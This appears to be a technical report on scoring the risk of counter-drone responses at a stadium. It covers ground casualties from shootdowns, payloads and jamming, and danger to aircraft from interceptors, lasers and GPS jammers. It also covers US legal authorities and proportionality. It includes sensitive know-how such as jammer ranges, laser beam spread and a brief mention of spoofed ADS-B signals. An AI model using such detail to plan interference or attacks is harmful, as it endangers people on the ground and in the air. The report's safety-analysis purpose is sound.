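Smooth models of population density fit stadiums poorly. Pang and colleagues estimate the density near shops and other attractions by multiplying the area's average by $e^{1-r^2}$, where $r$ is the distance in kilometres. This multiplier is at most about 2.7, but the stands in the example are 200 times as crowded as the car park next to them. *PRREACH* (2025), which estimates the risk from drones with a weak rotor or in wind, fits a smooth curve to the population of Philadelphia's city blocks. Such a curve would blur the edge between stand and car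 park, where the filter needs the most detail.

Cameras could show where people are at the moment. *Risk Assessment for Autonomous Landing in Urban Environments using Semantic Segmentation* (Loera Ponce, Mercado-Ravell and colleagues, 2024) describes a system meant for drones choosing where to land. A neural network labels people, cars, grass and other things in images from the drone's own camera, and each label is given a risk level. A stadium could point fixed cameras at its car parks and stands, but the filter would need a count of people instead of a risk level.

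### Shelter, area struck and chance of death

Estimates of shelter vary less. Of the studies that Oh and Yoon review, one treats 75% of people in cities as sheltered and another 90%. Oh and Yoon use the share of ground that buildings cover, which is easy to measure but isn't the share of people who are indoors. A roof should stop the stadium drone. It would land with at most 216 joules of energy after falling 20 m, and one of the reviewed studies assumes that houses protect people against anything below 2,700 joules.

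The area struck is larger than the drone, because the wreck can clip someone standing beside its path. EASA's *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) gives 6.5 m² as the standard value for drones up to 1 m across. For multirotors that fall at more than 60° to the ground, it allows

$$A = F \pi \left(0.3 + \frac{w}{2}\right)^2$$

where 0.3 m is the radius of a person, $w$ is the drone's width in metres, and $F$ is a safety factor of at least 2.3 for bounces, flying blades and fragments. A drone 40 cm wide would strike 1.8 m². In the comments that EASA published on the guidelines, S. Pizziol objected that the model may not be cautious enough, since it leaves out some ways of losing control. A damaged drone that flies forward into the ground, for example, sweeps a longer strip than one that drops.

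Using 6.5 m² instead of 1 m² would make the score over the stands 0.65. This probably overstates the danger, because the formula assumes the wreck hits six or seven people at full force. In a packed stand, the first person hit would absorb much of the energy.

The chance of death is the least certain of these values. Oh and Yoon list published values from 0.01 to 1. They use 8–10% for their own drone, based on simulations and experiments on falls onto a dummy's head. Two older studies on their list assume certain death above impact energies of 80 and 92 joules, and this drone would probably exceed both even with air resistance. The formula used by Pang and colleagues gives only 1–2% for the same fall with a medium level of shelter. That figure already accounts for shelter, so a filter that also multiplied it by the share of people without shelter would count shelter twice.

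Crash tests should narrow the range. *Task A14* (Arterburn, Olivares and Bolte, 2021) evaluated the severity of drone impacts on people for the FAA. Unmanned Aerial Online reports that the project ran more than 512 impact tests and simulations with 16 drones and with objects such as batteries, weighing from 0.3 to 6 kg. The director of ASSURE, the university research alliance that did the work, said that older fatality data were "overly conservative" and mostly did not apply to small, flexible drones, according to Newswise's *ASSURE announces results of UAH-led drone ground collision study*.

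But non-fatal injuries can be serious. In *Ranges of Injury Risk Associated with Impact from Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, researchers flew drones into a crash-test dummy and dropped them on it. The risk of serious injury reached 11.6% in the flights and exceeded 50% in several of the falls. Heavier drones did more damage. A score that counts only deaths would leave out most of this harm.

These errors multiply. If the chance of death could be anywhere from 0.01 to 1 and the area struck anywhere from 1 to 6.5 m², the score over the stands could be anywhere from 0.01 to 6.5. The errors affect the comparison between the stands and the car park much less. The drone is the same in both places, so the area and the chance of death largely cancel out, and the stands remain about 670 times as dangerous. A filter can therefore be fairly reliable for choosing where to bring the drone down even if it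 is unreliable for judging whether the score is below a fixed threshold. It still needs good population data, which mattered most or nearly most in both of Oh and Yoon's sensitivity tests.

### Debris, payloads and jammed drones

A shootdown may create several falling objects. *Why Low Collateral Risk Is Critical in Anti Drone Operations*, a blog post by the counter-drone maker Eagle.One, warns that a drone that breaks apart in an interception can be more dangerous than one that falls whole. The filter has to score each piece, as well as the interceptor and any shots that miss, and add up the scores. Breakup doesn't always increase the danger, since light fragments are less likely to kill, but a loose battery is compact and heavy. *Quantifying Risk of Ground Impact Fatalities for Small Unmanned Aircraft* points to earlier trajectory models for explosive debris, which try to predict where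 the debris lands from its starting conditions, but after an interception those conditions are mostly guesswork.

Wind matters most for things that fall slowly. A parachute that lowers the drone at 5 m/s would cut the impact energy to about 14 joules, which is unlikely to kill anyone. But the descent from 50 m would take ten seconds, and a wind of 8 m/s could carry the drone 80 m, perhaps from the car park into the stands.

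An explosive payload can outweigh everything else in the score. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the drone carries a small charge and a 50% chance that the charge explodes on landing. If it does, half of the people within an area of 50 m² die. Over the stands, this adds

$$0.1 \times 0.5 \times 1 \times 50 \times 0.5 = 1.25$$

expected deaths to the original 0.1. Even a 1% chance of such a payload would more than double the score. People in a crowd shield one another from fragments, so the real figure may be lower, but the filter can't leave the payload out just because nobody has seen it.

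The danger from using a jammer depends mainly on whether the drone falls. Loera Ponce and colleagues note that most drones on the market return to their take-off point and descend slowly when they lose communication. If jamming made only 1 in 50 drones fall out of control, the score over the stands would be 0.002 instead of 0.1. That could be a strong argument for jamming, but the 1 in 50 is an assumption. The true figure depends on the drone's model, its settings and whether the jammer also blocks satellite navigation. Without navigation, the drone may not find its way back and may drift with the wind. A slow landing in a crowd can also injure people, because the rotors may still be turning. The filter should add up the possible outcomes (return, landing, drift and fall), each with its own chance and location. If it can't identify the drone's model, it should assume a higher chance of a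 fall.

### Which limit should the score meet?

SORA is the most detailed public method for scoring ground risk. The version in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) aims for less than one death on the ground per million flight hours. It gives each flight a ground-risk class from 1 to 10, based on the drone's size, its top speed and the highest population density in the area at risk. Each step up in class means roughly ten times the risk. Operators can lower the class with measures such as fitting a parachute or flying when fewer people are about. Finland's regulator has accepted only this version of SORA for new applications since 31 March 2026, according to Traficom's *EASA has published the SORA 2.5 risk assessment methodology*.

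For a drone less than 1 m across with a top speed of 25 m/s, the car park is on the line between classes 5 and 6, and the stands are in class 7. Most of the difference between the two places is lost, because everything above 50,000 people per km² is in the same band, whether the density is 60,000 or a million. SORA also excludes drones that carry weapons or explosives.

US range-safety limits, which protect the public from rockets, come closer to what a shootdown needs. The commercial launch rules that the FAA adopted in 2020 allow at most 0.0001 expected casualties per launch among the public on the ground. If a foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties, assuming it happened, the launch operator must be able to end the flight deliberately or show that the rocket is reliable enough. The second figure is the better comparison, because a drone that is shot down will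 fall. The car park's score of 0.00015 is below that figure, and the stands' score of 0.1 is 100 times as high. Both scores would be higher if they counted serious injuries as well as deaths, as the launch rules do.

Under the published US method for estimating collateral damage, military planners first check whether civilians or civilian buildings lie within the weapon's hazard area, and whether a different weapon or direction of attack would spare them. They estimate the number of casualties only at the fifth and last level, using typical occupancy by day, by night and during special events. Commanders may set a number of casualties above which someone more senior has to approve the strike. A counter-drone filter could also refer decisions to someone more senior, although there may be only seconds to do it. The rest of the method is a poor fit because it leaves out secondary explosions,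 such as an armed drone's payload going off, and assumes a chosen aim point on the ground, while where a drone's wreckage lands depends on its speed and the wind.

SORA's target of one death per million flight hours relies on making falls rare, so it can't be used directly as a threshold for shootdowns. Oh and Yoon assume about 30 failures per million flight hours. At that rate, flying over the car park would cause about 0.0045 expected deaths per million hours, far below the target. SORA could even permit a small drone to fly over the stands if its operator had strong enough evidence that it would stay in the air. A shootdown raises the chance of a fall from 30 in a million per hour to nearly 1, so that evidence no longer applies.

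Dividing by hours would also let the operator choose the result. Suppose a security company shoots down one drone over packed stands each year, at 0.1 expected deaths. If it counts the 200,000 hours a year that its teams keep watch, the rate is 0.0000005 deaths per hour, which meets the target. If it counts only the ten seconds that the shootdown takes, the rate is 36 deaths per hour, though the danger to people in the stands is the same. *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem*, by the aviation consultancy Egis, describes a related problem with drone operators who average the population density over a whole flight. According to SORA's guidance, such averages suit passengers, who are exposed to the risk throughout, better than people on the ground.

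An approving authority therefore needs a limit for each action, and the score should assume the drone will fall unless there is good evidence that the effector lets it land safely. The authority could start from the launch rules' 0.001, but it would have to decide whether to count serious injuries and which chance of death to use. With the published values of 0.01 and 1 for the chance of death, the same shot over the car park would score 0.000015, which is below 0.001, or 0.0015, which is above it. The choice of value alone could therefore decide whether the filter clears the shot.

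## How is the danger to other aircraft scored?

A response to a drone can also endanger people in the air. An interceptor may cross a helicopter's path, and a drone that turns away from one aircraft may fly towards another. The best-documented method of scoring such dangers is in the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), software that advises pilots to climb, descend or level off in the last minute before a possible collision. It is the successor to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners must carry. ACAS X gives each available manoeuvre a penalty score and recommends the one with the lowest score. It produces both the scores and the suggestion, but a filter could use the same calculation to check another program's suggestions.

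### What an alert costs

Collisions are too rare to be a practical measure of safety, so designers count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision.

In work for the FAA, Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, proposed a simple cost for each encounter:

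$$c = C + \lambda A$$

Here $C$ is 1 if the encounter ends in a near mid-air collision and 0 if it doesn't, $A$ is 1 if the system issues an alert and 0 if it doesn't, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for an alert. Without that penalty, the optimal policy would be to alert at the slightest risk. Pilots would soon distrust the system, and their manoeuvres would disturb other traffic.

The Flight Safety Foundation (2014) reports example weights of 1 for a near mid-air collision and 0.01 for an alert, with a reward of 0.0001 for being clear of conflict. An early design also applied a penalty of 0.01 for reversing an advisory, for example from climb to descend. At these weights, up to 100 alerts are acceptable to prevent one near mid-air collision, which means more than 1,000 alerts for each actual collision prevented. Nobody can measure the right trade-off. The 2010 report suggests choosing the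 value of $\lambda$ that delivers the required level of safety.

### Working back from the collision

The cost of a manoeuvre depends on what happens afterwards, including any advice the system gives later. ACAS X handles this with a recursion:

$$J^*(s) = \min_a \left[ c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, J^*(s') \right]$$

$J^*(s)$ is the lowest expected cost from situation $s$, $c(s,a)$ is the immediate cost of action $a$, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that the action leads to situation $s'$. Dynamic programming computes $J^*$ by starting at the moment when the aircraft pass, where the costs are known, and working backwards one step at a time.

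In a simplified example, two aircraft are flying towards each other and the software has two chances to act. A near mid-air collision carries a penalty of 1, and each new or stronger advisory carries a penalty of 0.01. If the aircraft are at the same height at the last chance, doing nothing leads to a near mid-air collision 60% of the time, so its expected penalty is 0.6. A climb cuts the risk to 20% and has an expected penalty of 0.01 + 0.2 = 0.21, so it is the better choice. If the aircraft are at clearly different heights, doing nothing carries a risk of 0.2% and an expected penalty of 0.002, which is lower than the penalty for any advisory.

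The software can now score the earlier decision. If the aircraft are staying close in height, waiting has a 30% chance of leaving them at the same height, and climbing now has a 5% chance:

$$\text{wait} = 0.3 \times 0.21 + 0.7 \times 0.002 = 0.064$$

$$\text{climb} = 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.21 + 0.95 \times 0.002 = 0.022$$

The software would advise a climb. If the aircraft are already drifting apart in height, waiting might have only a 3% chance of leaving them level. Waiting then carries a penalty of 0.008, while a climb that removes that chance carries a penalty of 0.012, so the software would wait. If the penalty for an alert were 0.1 instead of 0.01, the software would wait in both cases.

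*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that the real problem may involve as many as 10 million situations, which a desktop computer could work through in about ten minutes. For vertical manoeuvres, the software describes each situation by the difference in height, the two aircraft's rates of climb, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. It stores the resulting penalty scores in a table, so in flight it only has to look them up once a second.

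Sensors can't establish exactly which situation the aircraft are in, so ACAS X averages the costs over the possible situations, weighted by their probability. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the two aircraft in the example are drifting apart and a 20% chance that they are staying close. Waiting then has an average cost of 0.019 and climbing has an average cost of 0.014, so the software would advise a climb, even though waiting is better in the more likely situation. A filter that used only its best guess of each aircraft's position would wrongly advise waiting.

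When several aircraft are nearby, ACAS X scores each manoeuvre against each aircraft separately. It keeps the worst result for each manoeuvre, then chooses the manoeuvre whose worst result is least bad. Low risk from most of the aircraft therefore cannot offset high risk from one, but a manoeuvre that endangers three aircraft scores no worse than one that endangers a single aircraft to the same degree.

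In simulations reported by Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, ACAS X had a 47% lower collision risk than TCAS and issued 40% fewer alerts. But it issued 38% more alerts than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways. The model used to compute the table did not include such approaches, so the software treated aircraft that were close together by plan as a danger. Any filter that relies on a model of normal traffic could make the same mistake where traffic is unusual, such as over a stadium with police and television helicopters.

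### The version for small drones

ACAS sXu uses the same method for small drones, with different manoeuvres. Airliners generally climb and descend better than they turn, so their version gives only vertical advice. According to Katz and colleagues, the versions for unmanned aircraft use gentler climbs and descents and can also recommend turns. Turns are harder to coordinate, because two aircraft meeting head-on should both turn the same way, for example to the right, but when one is overtaking the other, they should turn in opposite directions. A drone that can hover could also change speed, but the studies that Katz and colleagues review found limited benefit from this so close to a collision.

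Recent work also proposes a smaller near-collision zone for small drones, since 500 ft is a large distance between two aircraft less than a metre across. That would cut unnecessary alerts, but a filter should not use the smaller zone when the other aircraft is a helicopter with people on board.

ACAS sXu can run without a pilot and usually finds other aircraft by radar or a shared data link, according to *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats* (2022). *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) notes that the necessary sensors are difficult to fit on small drones, and argues that crowded drone airspace needs a finer choice of manoeuvres than most existing systems offer.

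The basic scoring doesn't include people on the ground. ACAS X can add a penalty during flight to discourage descents at low altitude, but a drone avoiding a helicopter beside the stadium could still turn over the stands. A filter's score would also have to include the expected casualties along the new path.

### Advice to air traffic controllers

Controllers work further ahead in time than ACAS X and have more aircraft to consider. Trials with working controllers would provide the best evidence on AI tools that suggest reroutes. Simulations are easier to find, but they leave out much of the controller's job.

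*Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023) simulated air taxis under two layers of control. One balances the number of flights against airspace capacity, and the other uses a learned program to keep aircraft apart in flight. The study counted near mid-air collisions per flight hour and estimated actual collisions, defined as two aircraft coming within 10 m of each other horizontally.

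It uses a fixed risk ratio of 0.005 instead of simulating ACAS X, as if ACAS X prevented 199 out of every 200 near mid-air collisions. That is optimistic, because the ratio for ACAS X in the 2012 simulations was 0.048, almost ten times as high. Ratios are lower when both aircraft carry a collision avoidance system and follow its advice, but even then, the estimate for TCAS that Katz and colleagues cite is about 0.016. A score for a reroute shouldn't include any risk reduction from ACAS X, because ACAS X is there to catch the failures of air traffic control.

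Before showing a reroute, a filter would need to check the new path against the predicted path of every nearby aircraft, including those that had no part in the original conflict. It could then compare the smallest predicted gap with the required separation, commonly 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 ft vertically for aircraft en route. It should also count the aircraft in the sector that the new path enters, since a legal gap is less useful if that sector's controller has no room to handle an unexpected event.

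A filter needs a separate measure of workload. It could count the instructions and calls to neighbouring sectors that a suggestion requires, and measure the time left to make them. If one turn and a series of five speed changes both leave a gap of 6 nautical miles, the turn is probably the better suggestion. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos similarly cite the extra workload that large deviations create for pilots and controllers as a reason to keep ACAS X manoeuvres small.

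The filter must also withdraw advice for an aircraft that is following a collision-avoidance advisory. The 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, showed why pilots must put these advisories ahead of controllers' instructions. Once a controller hears that an aircraft is following an advisory, the controller must stop giving it separation instructions. A tool that kept suggesting turns for that aircraft would be worse than no tool. Katz and colleagues mention current research on language models that monitor safety and offer advice in context. Such models would need the same check, but nobody could inspect all their possible answers in advance, as one can with a table.

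### Why counting aircraft is not enough

Counting nearby aircraft can be a misleading way to score danger in the air, although it is the easiest. In more than four years of US TCAS alert data that Kochenderfer and colleagues presented in 2012, 51% of the alerts involved aircraft using visual procedures to pass 500 ft above or below each other. Another 12% came from approaches to parallel runways. Most of the alerts occurred during normal, safe operations, and few of the aircraft were on course to collide.

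TCAS therefore estimates the time to the closest approach:

$$\tau = \frac{r}{v}$$

where $r$ is the distance between the aircraft and $v$ is the speed at which it is shrinking. Suppose there are two aircraft 3 km from the stadium. If one is circling and the other is leaving, neither is getting closer. If both are flying in at 60 m/s, they will arrive in 50 seconds. A density score would be the same in both cases.

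Time alone can also understate the danger. Two aircraft flying side by side, 100 m apart, have almost no closing speed, so the formula gives a very long time even though one small turn could bring them together. TCAS uses a modified time that allows for the other aircraft accelerating towards it, and it checks height separately. A counter-drone filter also needs each aircraft's full position, because the effector determines which aircraft are at risk. An airliner 3,000 m above the stadium is out of reach of a net but may be in the path of a laser.

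### Protected volumes around aircraft

A counter-drone filter can draw a protected volume around each aircraft and block any response that would reach into it. If the response is an interceptor drone, the near-collision zone is a reasonable starting point for that volume, with extra room for tracking errors.

Suppose a police helicopter is 1,500 m away and flying towards the stadium at 50 m/s, and an interceptor needs 20 seconds to catch the drone and come down. The protected volume extends 500 ft, or about 152 m, ahead of the helicopter. Its edge will arrive in

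$$\frac{1{,}500 - 152}{50} \approx 27 \text{ seconds}$$

which leaves seven seconds to spare. If the helicopter's track is five seconds old, only two seconds remain. An operator who takes three seconds to confirm the launch will have used them up.

For a laser, the protected volume is defined by an angle around the beam. The laser at White Sands shut down when an aircraft came within about one degree of its line. A fixed angle gives the least warning close to the laser, where the beam is most dangerous. At 2 km, one degree is only 35 m, which a light aircraft flying at 70 m/s crosses in half a second. At 30 km, it is about 520 m, which an airliner flying at 230 m/s takes more than two seconds to cross. A filter that used each aircraft's speed could widen the angle for those nearby.

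The filter also has to account for the energy that travels past the target. Ignoring diffraction and haze, a beam that leaves a mirror of width $D$ and focuses at distance $f$ has spread to the following width at a greater distance $R$:

$$w = D\,\frac{R-f}{f}$$

If a 20 kW laser with a 30 cm mirror is focused on a drone 1 km away and misses, its beam is 2.7 m wide at 10 km, with an average intensity of about 3,500 watts per square metre. This is a few times stronger than sunlight and should not damage an airframe in a few seconds, but it is roughly 40 times the usual limit for a one-second exposure of the eye at the infrared wavelengths common in such lasers. Haze would weaken the beam, and it would have to point straight at the cockpit to endanger the pilots' eyes. Even so, the filter should check both the eye and airframe limits.

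For a jammer, the volume depends on the strength of the signal that reaches the aircraft. With a clear line of sight and simple antennas, the power received is

$$P_r = P\left(\frac{\lambda}{4\pi d}\right)^2$$

where $P$ is the jammer's power, $d$ is the distance and $\lambda$ here means the wavelength. At 10 km, a 1-watt jammer on the main GPS frequency would be about 16,000 times as strong as the minimum signal that the satellites are designed to deliver. At 20 km, it would still be 4,000 times as strong. An aircraft's GPS antenna faces the sky, which weakens signals from below, and buildings block some of the rest. The affected area could still be far larger than the stadium, so a filter that checked only for aircraft close to the drone would miss most of those at risk.

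Jamming satellite navigation can also degrade the filter's own data. Aircraft use satellite signals to work out the positions they broadcast by ADS-B, so those near an active jammer may broadcast wrong positions or none, just when the filter has to score the danger to them. Radar would then have to supply their positions.

Radio interference is a particular worry at airports. In *Shielding Airports from UAS Intrusion*, an article in Inside Unmanned Systems, Tom Adams of the counter-drone maker DroneShield says US agencies were initially hesitant about counter-drone equipment because they were unsure whether it would interrupt air traffic control. The same article describes BRO, a product from the Israeli company Omnisys that uses physics models, live environmental data and AI to recommend how to deploy and operate counter-drone systems. Omnisys promises fewer unnecessary airport shutdowns.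 The article's description of BRO includes no measure of the danger to aircraft, so an airport would have to ask whether and how BRO scores it.

### Aircraft missing from the picture

A low score can mean that the sky is empty or that the filter can't detect the aircraft in it. Gliders and ultralights may have no transponder. In a standard for systems that help drones avoid other aircraft, ASTM (2023) expects low-altitude traffic, including helicopters and crop dusters, to be a mix of aircraft that signal their presence and aircraft that don't. Drones add to the problem. Mosaic ATM and its partners built a prototype for the FAA that lets small drones avoid one another using Remote ID, a signal that broadcasts a drone's identity and position, but it does not cover encounters with crewed aircraft.

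The filter can use traffic density to estimate the risk from untracked aircraft. Suppose there is, on average, one untracked low-flying aircraft per 500 km² at the time of the match. An interceptor that operates within 1 km² then has about a 0.2% chance of sharing that area with one, even if the screen is empty. The filter could combine that chance with the risk from tracked aircraft. The estimate would be rough, but leaving out untracked aircraft would certainly understate the risk.

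Sensors can also report aircraft that aren't there. According to FAA guidance cited in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026), an aircraft with TCAS or ACAS X may briefly track itself as a threat. A counter-drone filter could make a similar mistake with its own interceptor and block the response. Someone flying a hostile drone might also broadcast a false ADS-B signal so that an airliner appears to be beside the drone. Airborne systems check ADS-B reports by querying the other aircraft's transponder before using them to avoid a collision. A filter on the ground could compare the reports with radar, but if the radar shows nothing, the filter would have to risk either wrongly blocking the response or allowing a shot near a real aircraft.

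### Asking the drone traffic system first

The defender may also have a good track of a drone without knowing that it has permission to be there. *Integrating Counter-UAS Systems into the UTM System for Reliable Decision Making* (Shoufan and Alkadi, 2021) proposes linking counter-drone systems to drone traffic management, the network of services that registers drones and authorises their flights. The counter-drone system would have access to one database of registered drones and another of permitted flights.

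When the system detects a drone, it checks whether the drone is broadcasting a genuine ID, whether the ID is in the register and still valid, and whether the drone has permission to fly at that place and time. If the drone passes every check, the system leaves it alone and keeps checking. A fake ID leads to immediate action, and a missing ID may too if nobody has permission to fly there. For other failures, the system asks the aviation authority for clarification, using one of eight query protocols. The authority may then contact the drone's operator.

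| Protocol | Problem | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No ID, but somebody has permission to fly there | Restore the ID, tolerate the drone, or stop it now or after a delay |
| 2 | Genuine ID in neither database | Repair the records, tolerate the drone, or stop it now or after a delay |
| 3 | ID missing from the register, but flight permitted | Repair the records or tolerate the drone |
| 4 | Expired ID and no permission | Repair the records, tolerate the drone, or stop it after a delay |
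| 5 | Expired ID, but flight permitted | Repair the records or tolerate the drone |
| 6 | Valid ID, but no permission | Repair the records, tolerate the drone, or stop it after a delay |
| 7 | Drone outside its permitted area | Drone returns, or the authority tolerates it or has it stopped after a delay |
| 8 | Drone beyond its permitted time | Flight ends, or the authority tolerates it or has it stopped after a delay |

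The delay gives the operator time to land, which is a sensible way to treat people who have made a mistake. But the first protocol is harsh when the person with permission to fly does not reply, or denies being the one in the air, because the authority then approves immediate action without a risk assessment. A missed message could therefore lead to a shootdown over a crowd. In other cases, the authority considers how critical the flight is and which no-fly zone it has entered. Neither measures what a falling drone or a stray beam could hit, so any approved response should still go through a risk-scoring filter.

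Shoufan and Alkadi simulated the queries with between 1 and 250 drones at once. Clarifying a single drone took about 2.5 seconds. With 50 drones whose IDs were missing from the register, the system handled them in parallel and took an average of about 3.3 seconds per drone. With 250 drones under the first protocol, three-quarters of the cases took less than seven seconds and the slowest took 7.5.

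These times are probably shorter than they would be in real use. The simulation ran on one computer, so it had no real network delays, and it left out the time a drone operator takes to notice a message and reply, which could easily be longer than everything else. The simulation also did not encrypt or authenticate messages, although Shoufan and Alkadi warn that fake messages could have fatal consequences.

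Even the simulated times are long enough to matter at the stadium. Shoufan and Alkadi allow 1.16 seconds for detection and classification, and assume that a drone lands at 4 m/s, so landing from 50 m would take 12.5 seconds. The 2.5-second query brings the total to about 16 seconds. In that time, a drone that ignored the order to land could fly about 320 m at 20 m/s. To finish while the drone was still 150 m from the stands, the process would have to start when it was about 470 m away. The calculation treats jamming as instantaneous, which is nearly true for jammers that transmit in all directions, but these are also the most likely to disturb other aircraft.

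The link would work only if people kept the databases up to date. A query could have saved the border agency's drone near Fort Hancock if the agency had logged the flight in a shared database. Otherwise, the query would have found no record of permission.

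## Which legal limits can software check?

Drone traffic databases can show whether a drone has permission to fly. A filter must also check whether the people who want to stop the drone are authorized to do so. The United States, the United Kingdom and Germany allow only certain bodies to jam or shoot down drones, and only under set conditions.

Some of these conditions are rules and others are standards. A speed limit is a rule because a measurement settles whether a driver broke it, while a duty to drive carefully is a standard because someone has to judge how much care the situation called for. Software can check who may act, where, when, with which effector, on which frequency and after what notice, because these are mostly matters of record. Deciding whether force is necessary, reasonable and proportionate takes judgement. Several of the rules also have exceptions that depend on a standard.

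### Who may stop a drone in the United States?

Stopping a drone can break federal laws against destroying aircraft, intercepting communications and interfering with computers or satellites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026). Congress has conditionally exempted certain bodies from these laws.

The military's counter-drone powers are in 10 U.S.C. 130i, and those of the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security are in 6 U.S.C. 124n. Both sections are titled *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*. In December 2025 the SAFER SKIES Act, part of the annual defence bill, widened the powers in 6 U.S.C. 124n and extended them to state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison services.

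| Law | Who may act | What they may protect | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. 130i | Armed forces, defence civilians and trained contractors | Sites tied to 11 kinds of defence mission | 31 December 2030 |
| 6 U.S.C. 124n(a)(1) | Departments of Justice and Homeland Security | The public generally, and designated sites | 30 September 2031 |
| 6 U.S.C. 124n(a)(2) | Trained state and local officers | People, large public events, critical infrastructure, prisons and other facilities | 31 December 2031 |

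The military's list does not include ordinary football stadiums, but it does include helping to protect the president. Soldiers with no authority at a stadium on most match days might therefore have it when the president attends. A filter that stored one answer per building would get this wrong.

A filter also needs the end date of each agency's authority. According to Commercial UAV News' *The Rising Threat Landscape*, Congress let the two departments' earlier powers expire on 30 September 2025. A filter that listed authorised agencies without end dates would have kept clearing their actions after that date.

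### The conditions for local police

The details are in an interim rule, part 124 of title 6 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which opens with *Purpose and scope*. The rule took effect on 1 July 2026, during the football World Cup. ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026) reports that officials had recorded more than 600 drone incursions into restricted airspace around the American venues by then, and that federal teams could not cover the threat alone. The public could comment on the rule until 4 September, so the final version may differ.

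Officers who only detect drones and warn their pilots take an online course. Jamming a drone, taking control of it or destroying it requires a two-week residential course run by the FBI. The officer operating the effector must hold both a certificate for that type of effector and a remote pilot's certificate, even if a certified colleague is supervising. Contractors may maintain the equipment but may not operate it against a drone. By 1 July the FBI's centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. A filter that checked local officers' certificates would therefore probably have blocked every response at most American stadiums.

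Much of the rule translates easily into software, though some of the time limits are softer than they look.

| Condition | What software can compare | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Certificate against the FBI's database | Nowhere |
| Effector | Make and model against the government's lists | Nowhere, once the lists are filled in |
| Frequency and power | Settings against those agreed beforehand | Whether a software update makes a "material" change |
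| Period | Time against the signed plan, which may run for 30 days, or 365 at a fixed site | Whether a change of threat calls for a new notice |
| Advance notice | Submission date against a 30-day minimum | Whether 30 days was feasible |
| Notice to the FAA | Time since activation against five minutes | Whether five minutes was practicable |

Police may also act without advance notice if a drone poses an imminent risk to life and there is no practicable way to coordinate first, but they must send the notices within two hours. A filter that treated missing notice as a hard limit would block a lawful response in such an emergency. It should instead prompt the operator to declare an emergency, then record the answer. The exception still requires certified staff and authorised equipment, so those two checks can remain hard limits.

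The frequency rule depends on a decision that is still in dispute. In July the US communications regulator, the FCC (2026), gave state and local agencies near-term permission to transmit with listed systems. CTIA, the mobile-phone industry's trade association, then asked the FCC to reconsider, arguing that the ruling departs from the agency's own interpretation of jamming (Davis Wright Tremaine, *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions*, 2026). If CTIA wins, a jammer that passes the check now could fail it later with no change to the statute. Every stored rule therefore needs a source, a date and a person responsible for updating it.

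The rule may also cover the filter itself. The police must state each system's software version in their plan, and they must coordinate again if an update materially changes the system's transmissions or other factors that could affect aviation safety. An update that shrinks the protected volume around aircraft would arguably be such a change.

### Reasonable force and credible threats

Both statutes permit "reasonable force" to destroy a drone, and 6 U.S.C. 124n adds "if necessary". Neither defines "reasonable force". In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), a case about force against a person, the US Supreme Court held that the constitutional test of reasonableness is "not capable of precise definition or mechanical application", and a test like that is difficult to program.

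The interim rule is more specific and requires police to reasonably determine that a drone poses a credible threat before they act against it. The test is what a reasonable person with the police operator's training and experience would conclude from everything the operator knows. Possible signs of a threat include flight in restricted airspace, an approach towards the protected site, a suspicious attachment and failure to respond to a warning. One telling sign can be enough, but a history of drones at the same place is not enough without some current sign that this particular drone is dangerous.

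Software can collect these signs, but the certified people closest to the event must make the determination in real time, and a high threat score cannot replace it. The Code of Federal Regulations also allows commanders to order an operator to hold fire, but not to order an action that the operator considers unjustified. A filter that blocks a shot has much the same effect as an order to hold fire. A system that fired by itself, or a police force that treated a clearance as an order, would be hard to reconcile with the rule.

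Under the proportionality rule, police must not take an action that creates a greater risk to public safety than the threat it addresses. That risk includes debris, disrupted communications and danger to aircraft. The rule is close to a formula, since it amounts to comparing the threat score with the response-risk score, if both use the same unit.

Suppose they are, and the chance that the stadium drone is armed is $q$. If an armed drone reaches the stands, its charge kills 25 people. An unarmed drone harms nobody if left alone. Shooting always brings the drone down, but half of the charges still explode on landing. With the earlier figures for the wreck and the charge, the expected deaths are

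$$\text{leave it alone} = 25q$$

$$\text{shoot over the stands} = 0.1 + 12.5q$$

$$\text{shoot over the car park} \approx 0.00015 + 0.02q$$

Shooting is the lesser risk only if $q$ is above 0.8% over the stands, or above about 6 in a million over the car park.

The comparison helps stop reckless shots over a crowd, but it is close to useless for protecting a harmless drone over a car park, because almost any stray drone would fail a 6-in-a-million standard of innocence. Other parts of the rule have to protect that drone: the need for a credible threat, the duty to use the least disruptive means that would work, and the expectation that police will warn the pilot first if they have the equipment and the time. Over the stands, the answer depends on whether $q$ is nearer 0.5% or 2%, which nobody can measure in a few seconds.

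Armed forces write their own standards into rules of engagement, and police write theirs into use-of-force policies under constitutional and local law. In Commercial UAV News, a former US Navy fighter pilot argues that military rules suit drones better because they allow fast decisions under uncertainty. The same article recommends a domestic model based on law enforcement, which is the stronger position because police have a duty to protect everyone below the drones.

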